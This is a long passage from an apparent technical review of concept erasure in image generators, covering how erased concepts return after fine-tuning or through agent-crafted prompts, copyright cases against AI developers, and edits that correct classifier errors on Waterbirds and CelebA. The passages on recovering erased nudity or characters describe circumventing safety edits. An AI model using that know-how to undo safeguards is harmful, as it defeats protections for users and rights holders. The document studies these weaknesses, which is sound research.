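One kind of defence simulates later training while the developer is still editing the model. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that leading edits largely failed after fine-tuning, and they built ResAlign to keep harmful content from returning.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, had a deliberate opponent in mind. Their method, which they applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, prepares the model so that relearning the target damages related abilities. Someone who retrains it on nudity should find that it gets worse at drawing skin. For small training steps, the added objective is approximately

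$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\approx-\mathcal{L}(D_f)+\tau\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f)\|^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r)$$

Here D_f contains pictures of the erased concept, D_r pictures of retained ones, τ is the size of a retraining step and ζ is a weight. Minimising the first term keeps the model bad at generating the erased concept. The middle term slows retraining by flattening the slope it follows. The last term makes the slopes for the two sets of pictures point in opposite directions, so that a retraining step that improves the model's pictures of nudity worsens its pictures of skin.

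Aladawi, Alam and Karray object in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) that this self-destruction can't distinguish malicious from legitimate training, and that preparing the model takes about two hours on expensive hardware. Their alternative takes about six minutes and works on an already edited model. It identifies the directions the network uses for visually similar things, then continues the training while keeping its updates out of those directions.

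The paper tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh and golf balls, using ten rounds of fine-tuning on increasingly distant pictures. It counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it at least 30% of the time and a CLIP score had also nearly recovered. Recognition of Van Gogh's style peaked at 71.4% after plain ESD-u and at 28.6% with the defence, which counts as complete protection but is only just under the threshold. Golf balls still came back with the defence, though later, which contradicts the paper's claim that subsequent fine-tuning *cannot* undo the erasure. The defence restricts updates only during the hardening step, so whoever trains the model next can update it without that restriction.

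For golf balls edited with ESD-u, using neighbours that look similar, such as pearls and eggs, delayed the return longer than using other sports balls. The defence also can't fix an edit that failed in the first place. Unified Concept Editing had left golf balls recognisable in 80% of pictures, and hardening didn't help. Liu and Zhang also found that this method failed to remove golf balls, with 68.5% still recognisable.

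Several edits in this experiment held up without a defence. Van Gogh's style didn't return in models edited with ESD-x, Unified Concept Editing or Receler, and golf balls didn't return in models edited with Receler. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-u was more vulnerable because it changes the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the edit after every round of training, as He and colleagues recommend. In a preliminary test by Alam and colleagues, repeating the original edit recovered 60% to 86% of the earlier safety level, depending on the method. These percentages are hard to interpret because the 86% is for RECE, whose robustness score implies that fine-tuning had made the edited model safer, so there should have been nothing to recover.

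### Does "recoverable" mean "useless"?

Most recovery tests are irrelevant to people who encounter a concept by accident, because these people don't search for vectors or retrain models. Tests with plain prompts are closest to their experience. In those tests, Unified Concept Editing cut recognition from about 78% to 4.4%, although it failed the vector search badly.

An erased concept can also return by chance, without anyone choosing the noise or the prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examines concepts that reappear under ordinary starting noise. It attributes this to standard edits suppressing the main region of noise that leads to the concept but leaving smaller regions active. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) calls this "probabilistic forgetting" and proposes training against the noise that causes it. The sampling program also matters. Lu and colleagues' plain-prompt figures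 come from a program that adds no fresh randomness. With two common programs that do, recognition was 13% to 14% for ESD-u, 17% to 18% for Unified Concept Editing and 20% to 21% for ESD-x. If those figures count the best of several attempts, as in the noise test, a single attempt would succeed less often.

For a user who isn't trying to recover the erased concept, an untested sampling program or fine-tuning after the edit is therefore a greater risk than an attack that succeeds in a laboratory.

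Users of a hosted service can't normally change the weights or supply a vector, so the relevant results are those for text and visual context. Even with text alone, the language-model agents described earlier brought back concepts erased with ESD in about half their pictures. A service that lets users alter photographs should give more weight to the inpainting test than to any prompt test.

Even so, an edit that sometimes fails can be useful to an operator who has other safeguards. Suppose an edit lets through one deliberate request in five and a filter misses one unsafe picture in ten. If the two fail independently, only one request in 50 succeeds, compared with one in ten with the filter alone. But they may not fail independently, because the filter may not recognise an unusual picture that gets past the edit, so the operator would have to measure the two together.

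The inference is nearly right for someone who has the weights and wants the erased concept. An edit that can be undone in minutes won't stop a determined person, who may not need to undo it if the unedited model is still available. The edit could still deter people who lack the skill or patience to undo it, but none of these experiments measured how many would give up. The defences might make the concept harder to recover, but the available tests are too narrow to show by how much.

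People with the weights also do most of the harmless training described above. If that training brings an erased concept back, they can repeat the edit, which is quick with Unified Concept Editing. But the developer has to know that the original model was edited, keep the list of target concepts, and test the new model for them after each round of training.

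## Does erasing styles and characters solve the copyright problem?

Copyright is a common reason for erasing a concept. An artist's style, a cartoon character, a memorised photograph and a company's logo raise different legal questions, but papers on erasure tend to treat them as much the same problem.

Copyright protects a particular expression, such as a painting, but generally not ideas or techniques. A living painter can stop people from copying her pictures, but usually not from painting new subjects with her colours and brushwork. Van Gogh is the usual test case for style erasure, but erasing his style removes nothing that copyright protects, because the copyright in his paintings ran out long ago.

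Copyright can protect a character in its own right, even in a scene that nobody has drawn before. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court that covers California set three conditions for this protection: the character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Superman would easily meet these conditions, but an ordinary strong man in a cape would not.

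A memorised training image is one that the generator can reproduce almost exactly. Reproducing an image that is still in copyright is the clearest case of copying. Brands and logos fall mainly under trade mark law, which restricts how businesses use one another's marks, although copyright can also protect a logo as a drawing.

### What the courts have decided

A copyright owner may object to three separate acts: copying works to train a generator, keeping a copy in its weights, and producing an infringing picture. Courts in three countries have had to consider such objections. In England, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI and then Suno, which sells a music generator. In California, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, an image generator company. The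 table shows how three of the cases stand in early December 2026.

| Case | Copying for training | Copy in the weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v Stability AI | Not decided | No infringing copy; Getty has appealed | Copyright not decided; limited trade mark infringement |
| GEMA v Suno | Infringement | Infringement | Infringement |
| Studios v Midjourney | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |

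Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The English court therefore never ruled on whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes copyright. The Munich court, however, found in July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs for training in the United States, and its reasoning included 30 pages on the American doctrine of fair use. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. The ruling may therefore not apply to a developer with lawful access.

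Fair use is also Midjourney's main defence. American courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the argument has had some success in earlier AI cases, partly because the copyright owners failed to prove market harm. The California court hasn't yet ruled on the defence. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that the company left nothing out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

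Erasure can't undo the copying that happened before the edit, and it can lead to more. ESD needs only a character's name, but some other methods need pictures, and a developer who collects film stills of Superman to erase him is copying them again.

The English judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a downloaded model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it won't settle whether the training was lawful.

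The Munich court reached the opposite result in *GEMA v OpenAI* in November 2025. It held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. It applied the same reasoning to Suno's music generator and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original information but is still a copy.

The Freelance, a magazine for journalists, calls this a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The two courts also considered different facts. Getty acknowledged that the weights don't store or reproduce the training images, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, whereas GEMA could point to particular songs that the model had output. The English court did not have to decide what would follow if someone extracted a particular photograph from Stable Diffusion. A model that had memorised one might count as an infringing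 copy even under Smith's reasoning.

If the English ruling survives the appeal, the weights usually contain no copy for an edit to remove. Under the Munich approach, they may contain one, and an edit would have to remove the memorised work itself, so that no name or caption could still produce it.

Erasure can help most with copyright claims about a model's outputs. Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI included a claim about pictures that Stable Diffusion produced from particular prompts, but Getty dropped that claim after Stability AI blocked the prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). Blocking the prompts helped to end part of a major lawsuit without any change to the model's weights, but it left open whether the earlier pictures had infringed copyright.

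Getty did win on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put its watermarks on generated pictures. The findings covered only versions 1 and 2, and the evidence came from Getty's own tests, not from ordinary users, according to *Major win for Stability AI in UK* by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Erasing the watermarks from the model's output would have dealt with this complaint. It would also have removed the most visible sign that the model had learned from Getty's pictures, making the copying harder for an owner to discover.

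A Munich court's order against Suno bars outputs that closely imitate six well-known German songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. A reliable edit could help a company comply with such an order. The EU's highest court may soon address outputs further. In November 2026, one of its advisers suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports, but the opinion doesn't bind the court.

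The Midjourney case is the closest to the erasure experiments because it is about characters. The studios object that users can generate Superman, Bart Simpson or Darth Vader with a prompt. One of their claims is contributory infringement, which would make Midjourney responsible for what its users do. Midjourney has asked the judge to reject that claim, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability. The studios reply that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October.

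If the studios' reading is right, erasing the characters could help a developer show that it wasn't promoting them. But a list of the characters it had erased would also show that it knew the generator could draw them. Knowledge also mattered in the Getty case. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes Smith's finding that, if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed the watermarks.

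### Suppression and removal

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's outputs is no substitute for removing information from it. An edited generator may stop drawing a character while its weights still hold whatever they held about it before. If the law treats those weights as a copy, the edit has not removed that copy.

In their paper on concept ablation, Kumari and colleagues chose several captions that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a memorised training picture, such as a film poster, and fine-tuned the model to link each caption to other pictures instead. Near copies then almost disappeared from the outputs for those captions. This is useful to an owner who is worried about outputs, but it doesn't show whether the poster is gone from the weights. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Robust Concept Erasure in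 Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, a model that passes tests with ordinary prompts may still reproduce erased content when given other inputs.

The best argument for erasure is that copyright owners lose money mostly through outputs. A copy that nobody can see doesn't compete with a film poster, and a court can order a company to stop producing certain pictures without examining what remains in the model's weights. The American case *Bartz v. Anthropic* gives this some support. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on lawfully bought books was fair use. He noted that the plaintiffs hadn't claimed that infringing text reached users, since Anthropic had filters to prevent it, and that such outputs would have made it a different case.

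The distinction between suppression and removal may also matter less in practice than in theory. An owner usually proves that a model contains a work by getting the model to reproduce it. If an edit defeats every attempt, the owner loses that proof, whether or not the work remains in the model. The recovery tests described earlier could therefore become legal evidence. Recovering a near-exact copy of a particular photograph would be better evidence than recovering a character, provided the tester didn't supply the photograph. Further training can teach a model a character it had never learned, and a search may assemble one from harmless parts, but neither is a plausible explanation for a near-exact copy.

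The case for erasure is strongest for a company that keeps its weights private and faces claims only about outputs. It is weaker for an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads the model receives whatever the weights contain and can undo the edit. It may fail in Munich even for a private model, because the court there treated memorisation in the model as an infringement separate from the outputs.

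### A character without its name

A generator can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse from a prompt that doesn't name him. Suppose a developer has erased "Mickey Mouse" and a user asks for "a cheerful cartoon mouse with round black ears, red shorts, white gloves and big yellow shoes". The edit changed what the name does in cross-attention, but the new prompt uses only retained concepts, which work as before. If those features appeared together mostly in pictures of Mickey during training, the network may add the rest of him. To prevent this, an edit would have to change how the generator draws ears, gloves and shorts, or at least how it combines them, which would make it worse at drawing other cartoon mice.

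Avoiding the name doesn't make the picture lawful either. A court would compare the picture with the protected character, so the prompt matters little.

In tests, language-model agents found characters erased with ESD much harder to recover than Van Gogh's style. This helps copyright owners, because copyright protects characters but not style. But the agents still recovered Mickey Mouse in one of every five pictures, a rate unlikely to satisfy Disney.

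Even a much lower rate might not reduce a company's liability in proportion. Suppose users make 100,000 attempts to get a character, and an edit cuts the success rate from 95% to 1%. The service still produces 1,000 pictures of the character. In the United States, a copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which courts set per infringed work, not per copy. A court could consider the developer's efforts when setting the amount, but 1,000 copies of one work could lead to the same single award as 95,000.

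The hit rate also doesn't measure how often pictures infringe copyright. A detector such as CLIP may label a generic cartoon mouse "Mickey Mouse", or miss a drawing that closely copies a lesser-known character. Human judgements are closer to the legal question. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 people rate how closely pictures resembled the work of particular artists, some of them living, and the ratings fell after erasure with ESD. But the raters judged similarity of style, so even a high rating wouldn't mean that a picture infringed copyright.

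### The cost to lawful uses

Whether a picture of a protected character is lawful can depend on why someone made it. American fair use can cover parody and criticism, and British law has exceptions for both. A cartoonist might want Mickey Mouse in a drawing that mocks Disney's lobbying, or a lecturer might want Superman in an altered costume to make a point about the original. Erasing a character from a model's weights blocks these users along with everyone else, because the edit applies regardless of the picture's purpose.

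Erasing a character from a model can outlast the character's copyright. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse has been in the public domain in the United States since January 2024, but later versions are still protected. An edit that targets the name "Mickey Mouse" removes both. Removing only the protected versions would be difficult because current methods have trouble separating similar concepts, such as cats and panthers.

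For a hosted service, run-time methods or filters have an advantage because the operator can relax them for a particular user or switch them off when a copyright expires. Permanent changes to the weights are less flexible. They make more sense for a memorised photograph, because few people have a lawful reason to want a near-exact copy from a generator, and removing one picture should do little harm to other images.

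Style is the hardest case to justify on copyright grounds. Erasing a living painter's style gives her more protection than copyright does, and takes a lawful option away from students, illustrators and anyone else who wants to paint as she does. It can also make the model worse at reproducing other painters' styles, as happened when ESD-u erased Van Gogh's. The painter may still have a good reason to ask for erasure, since she can lose commissions to cheap imitations even if each one is lawful, and a developer may decide to respect her wishes. The developer might then argue in an American court that its generator does less harm to the market for her work, because the effect on that market is one of the four fair use factors.

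## How can a classifier's errors on some groups be corrected by editing?

The usual test case is Waterbirds, the benchmark with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) and found that a standard network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had presumably memorised those 56 instead of learning to ignore the background. For hair colour in CelebA, a standard network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

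An edit can correct such errors only if the network has learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether it had by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any pictures of birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

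They also found that the classifier's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird" and a negative total means "landbird", and a picture of a waterbird on land has a bird feature of +1 and a background feature of −1. If the bird's weight is 1 and the background's is 1.5, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier wrongly answers "landbird". Reducing the background's weight to 0.5 would make the total +0.5 and correct the answer.

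### Rewriting a rule

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) treats a layer of the network as a memory. At each place in the picture, the layer turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. The paper's main example is a classifier that recognises cars with ordinary wheels but not with wooden ones. The edit makes the key for a wooden wheel produce the value for an ordinary wheel, so later layers respond as if the wheel were ordinary.

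The edit needs a pair of pictures, such as a car and the same car with wooden wheels. The new keys k* come from the wooden wheels, just before the chosen layer, and the desired values v* come from the ordinary wheels, just after it. The program then solves

$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\|v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{T}$$

where S is the set of places that the wheel covers, f is the layer, and W and W′ are its old and new weights. The main direction of the new keys is d, and C summarises the keys of other pictures. The constraint leaves only the vector Λ free, so the edit changes the layer's response to a key k in proportion to the single number (C⁻¹d)·k.

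Using C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect along directions that other pictures use heavily. Suppose keys have two coordinates, d is (1, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because other pictures vary mostly along the first coordinate. Then C⁻¹d is (0.01, 1). The new key (1, 1) gets a score of 1.01 and an ordinary key (1, 0) gets 0.01, so the edit changes the ordinary key's value about 1% as much as the new key's. Without C, it would change it half as much.

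Santurkar and colleagues tested on real photographs whether editing could help a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and edited the network to treat the snowy road as a road. The error rate fell for several kinds of vehicle, not just police vans. Further training on the same pair of pictures didn't help. Accuracy on 246 other pictures containing snow, such as pictures of skis, fell only slightly, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three pictures.

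They also edited a CLIP classifier that labelled household objects as iPods whenever someone attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Making the classifier treat the written word as a blank area corrected all of these errors. Further training corrected many of them too, but it could make the classifier worse at recognising real iPods.

The tests didn't include Waterbirds, where the method would need some care. If an edit made the network treat water as land, a classifier that still relied on the background would be more likely to call every bird a landbird. Mapping both backgrounds to something neutral, like the blank area in the iPod example, would make more sense.

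The engineer must also decide which layer to edit. Santurkar and colleagues chose it by comparing results on validation pictures (labelled pictures held back from training). Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) calculate it in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. Their method, which can work with only one clean picture, gradually blends a picture containing the misleading feature into a clean version, measures how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the classifier's answer, and edits the layer where an edit should have the most effect.

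Yang and colleagues also explain why teaching a network about unfamiliar things is riskier than correcting its use of familiar ones. C reflects only the keys used to compute it. If the key for a wooden wheel points in a direction that those keys don't cover, the formula can't fully prevent changes to the network's other responses. This problem shouldn't arise for a network trained on Waterbirds, because both backgrounds appear many times in its training images.

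### Switching off components

Disabling some parts of a network can also improve it. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a method called COAR for finding those parts. The researchers edited an image classifier whose parts are 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture.

Switching off one filter at a time is a poor guide to what happens when many are off together. COAR therefore switches off a random subset, often 5% of the filters, by setting their weights to zero. It records the margin for a given picture, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one. After many random subsets (100,000 for a classifier of this size trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs), it fits a linear model:

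$$\text{margin}\approx b+\sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here m_i is 1 if filter i is on and 0 if it is off, so w_i estimates what the filter adds to the margin. Suppose a waterbird on land has a margin of −1, and two filters have weights of −0.8 and −0.5. The linear model predicts that switching both off will raise the margin to 0.3, which would make the classification correct.

Networks aren't linear, so Shah and colleagues tested the predictions by switching off new random subsets of filters and comparing the predicted margins with the actual ones. On the ImageNet classifier, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they estimated each filter's effect by switching off only that filter.

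To choose which filters to switch off permanently, the method compares target pictures (T), which the edit should improve, with reference pictures (R), which it should leave alone. Each filter gets the score

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/n_T+\sigma_i^2(R)/n_R}}$$

where μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of w_i over the n pictures in each set. This is the statistic of an ordinary t-test. A strongly negative score means that the filter lowers the margin on target pictures relative to the others, and does so consistently.

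On Waterbirds, switching off 210 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, switching off 26 filters raised it from 47% to 85%. The method used 20 random training pictures from each group to find these filters.

The edit to the CelebA classifier also reduced its overall test accuracy by 5%, from 96%. Among 10,000 portraits with the same proportions as the training set, about 85 would show blond men. The edited classifier would get at least 32 more of these right but make nearly 500 more mistakes overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for and which mistakes do the most harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that switching filters off is probably not the best way to edit a network. They used it mainly to test whether their estimates were useful.

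### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, changed the weight of just one connection per class, in the classifier's last layer. To find it for Waterbirds, they copied the classifier and trained only the copy's last layer to recognise the background instead of the bird. They scored each connection in that layer by how active it was, how sensitive the answer was to it, and how specific it was to one background. They used these scores to choose which connection to edit in the original classifier.

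If w is the list of weights for a class and w_j is the chosen one, the new value is

$$w_j'=r\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}\right)+(1-r)\,w_j$$

With r = 1, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one. A smaller r tilts the boundary less. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the edit changes the first, the expression in brackets is −1.05/0.5 = −2.1. With r = 0.13, the new weight is 0.13 × (−2.1) + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.16, about a third of the old one.

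The best setting was about 13% for Waterbirds and about 65% for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA.

Hakemi and colleagues' claim that their method needs no group labels is only partly true. They choose r by tracking each group's accuracy and stopping when a different group becomes the worst, which requires group labels for some pictures. Finding the weight also required 16,788 labelled pictures for Waterbirds and 202,599 portraits labelled by sex for CelebA. The CelebA figure is the whole collection, so it includes the test pictures, though without their hair-colour labels.

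A single weight may also serve more than one purpose. In a test with handwritten digits, the method could make an odd-even classifier fail on any chosen digit except 3 without affecting the others. This is probably because 3 shares nearly all its features with 8. Cats and panthers also share features, which makes it difficult to erase cats from an image generator without damaging its images of panthers.

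### Erasing an attribute from the features

Another approach is to remove the background from the features before the last layer uses them. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a picture's group, under any convex loss (the kind of error measure ordinarily used to train a linear classifier), exactly when the groups have the same average features. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's loss on a group can't be lower than it would be if every picture in the group were replaced by the group's average. If the averages are equal, the predictor would then give every picture the same output, which is a constant guess.

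LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-M^{+}PM\,(x-\mu)$$

Here x is a picture's list of features and μ is the average list. M rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original features and takes seconds to apply.

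The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Suppose one feature is always +1 or −1 for pictures with land backgrounds and +3 or −3 for pictures with water backgrounds, with both signs equally common in each group.

| Background | Values | Average | Size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | −3, +3 | 0 | 3 |

Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A linear classifier trained in the usual way learns to give every picture the same score, which is no better than chance. But a classifier that ignores the sign separates the two backgrounds perfectly, and a small neural network easily learns to do that. Even a cut-off at 2 would identify the background correctly in three quarters of the pictures if the two backgrounds were equally common. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of wrong answers isn't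 a convex loss.

Another difficulty is that, on Waterbirds, LEACE has to damage the feature that the classifier should use. A perfect bird feature would be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, whatever the background. Its average in the training set would still be 0.85 for pictures with water and 0.02 for pictures with land, because most birds on water are waterbirds and most birds on land are landbirds. LEACE can only make these averages equal by changing the feature.

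He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. When the attribute and the right answer are associated, an edit can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and among pictures with the same answer only if it also removes everything a linear predictor could use to find the answer. They tested LEACE with four image models on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. The erased attribute remained detectable among pictures with the same answer in all four models, and the loss of accuracy on the main task was close to what they had predicted from their theory.

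They also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version equalizes the averages separately for each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. They aimed to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share features, so they didn't measure whether a classifier became fairer. In both versions, the guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit.

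*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) presents a method intended to remove what LEACE misses. The method trains a small neural network, called a probe, to detect the attribute from the features, then calculates how to change each picture's features to make the attribute harder to detect. Before making the change, it finds the picture's nearest neighbours among unedited pictures and keeps only the part of the change that follows the ways those neighbours differ from one another. This is meant to keep the edited features realistic and so protect other information. The method also limits the size of each change, repeats the process many times, and regularly trains a new probe to detect any remaining information about the attribute.

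The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then removes the main directions in which one group varies more than the other. In the example above, the variance is 1 for land and 9 for water, so the second step would remove the feature that LEACE left in.

Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 CelebA attributes from CLIP features. After LEACE and two other methods, a newly trained probe still predicted the erased attribute 4 to 7 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. After MANCE++, it did hardly any better than that baseline. The researchers also set a limit of three points on how much accuracy other attributes could lose. MANCE++ stayed within this limit for all 40 erased attributes when the other attributes were only weakly related to the erased one, but for 34 when they were closely related, as lipstick is to sex.

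These results don't guarantee that a different probe would also fail. The test set for each attribute contained only 300 pictures, so the accuracy for a single attribute could easily be off by three points, although the averages over many attributes are more reliable. Avitan and colleagues measured how well the attribute was hidden, but didn't test whether a hair-colour classifier made fewer mistakes on blond men. A classifier could make fewer of those mistakes by giving sex less weight, without hiding it at all.

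### The simple rival: retraining the last layer

The network already represents what the birds look like, so the obvious remedy is to retrain only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one, left the rest of the network unchanged, and trained the new layer on a small set in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. They built this set from the validation pictures by keeping the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. They repeated the sampling and training ten times and averaged the weights.

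The table compares the results with those of the two edits researchers tested on the same benchmarks. The percentages are worst-group accuracies before and after correction.

| Method | What changes | Labelled pictures used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | The whole last layer | A balanced part of the validation set | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| COAR | 210 filters (Waterbirds) or 26 (CelebA) | 20 per group | 64% → 83% | 47% → 85% |
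| Single weight | One weight per class | 16,788 (Waterbirds) or 202,599 (CelebA) | 75.3% → 93.2% | 48.8% → 84.9% |

Last-layer retraining is as good as the single-weight edit on Waterbirds and better than both edits on CelebA. The 0.3-point difference on Waterbirds means little because the benchmark contains labelling errors. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. COAR started from a weaker classifier on Waterbirds and gained about as many points as last-layer retraining did.

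Last-layer retraining also reduced average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, so COAR's 5% loss on CelebA isn't unusual. For their Waterbirds averages, Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set, where mismatched backgrounds are rare. The test set contains more of them, which probably explains much of the gap between their average of 98.1% before the correction and Shah and colleagues' 87%.

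Retraining the whole network is not clearly better. Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to reduce the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This method reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, but it needs a group label for every training picture. It also failed at first, because a network that gets every training picture right has no worst group left to improve. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights.

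In principle, retraining the last layer can produce the same classifier as either the single-weight edit or LEACE. The single-weight edit changes only the last layer, and LEACE's formula can be merged into that layer's weights because the layer is linear. With enough balanced data, retraining should therefore find a last layer at least as good as either edit produces. Balanced data would also remove the conflict that He and colleagues describe, since bird and background would no longer be associated, but anyone who has such data can retrain the last layer instead.

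### Finding the group first

All these corrections assume that someone knows which feature misleads the classifier. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such features. For each label, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to predict when the original classifier would be wrong. In one test, the original classifier judged whether people in CelebA were old or young. The researchers had strengthened the link between age and sex in its training data. Old women and young men made up 33% of the pictures but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. Because CLIP also handles text, the method could find captions that described the errors.

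People can also describe a classifier's errors in words. In Lee, Lam and colleagues' *Clarify* (2024), 26 people without expert training looked at pictures with a given label, some of which a classifier had got right and some wrong, and typed short phrases such as "forest" to describe the errors. The program used CLIP to divide the training pictures with that label into two sets based on each phrase, then retrained the classifier's last layer to do well on both. Participants spent less than three minutes per dataset on average.

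Each person's best phrase gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.8% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.4% and 31.1% after ordinary training on the same CLIP features. Picking the best phrase required group labels, so the phrase results are somewhat optimistic. Last-layer retraining with group labels reached 78.7% and 90.6%. Its Waterbirds result is 14 points lower than Kirichenko and colleagues' 92.9%, which shows how much the method depends on the underlying features.

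### When an edit is worth preferring

If an engineer has a few hundred pictures with group labels, last-layer retraining is a better first choice than editing. It takes minutes on one graphics card, has only one setting to tune, and did about as well as the edits or better on both benchmarks.

Rewriting a rule makes more sense than retraining the last layer when pictures of the failing case are hard to get. Santurkar and colleagues needed only one altered picture to improve recognition of vehicles in snow. An engineer retraining the last layer might have to collect snowy pictures of every kind of vehicle to get the same result. Rewriting can also correct many labels at once, because it changes how an earlier layer handles snow, which helps every label that depends on roads.

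COAR is useful when labels are scarce and computing time is plentiful. It needs only 20 pictures per group to choose the filters, though deciding how many to switch off takes further checking. It can also locate a problem within the model. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to other pictures then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Switching off 25 filters, found using just ten pairs of pictures with and without the square, brought it back to 84%.

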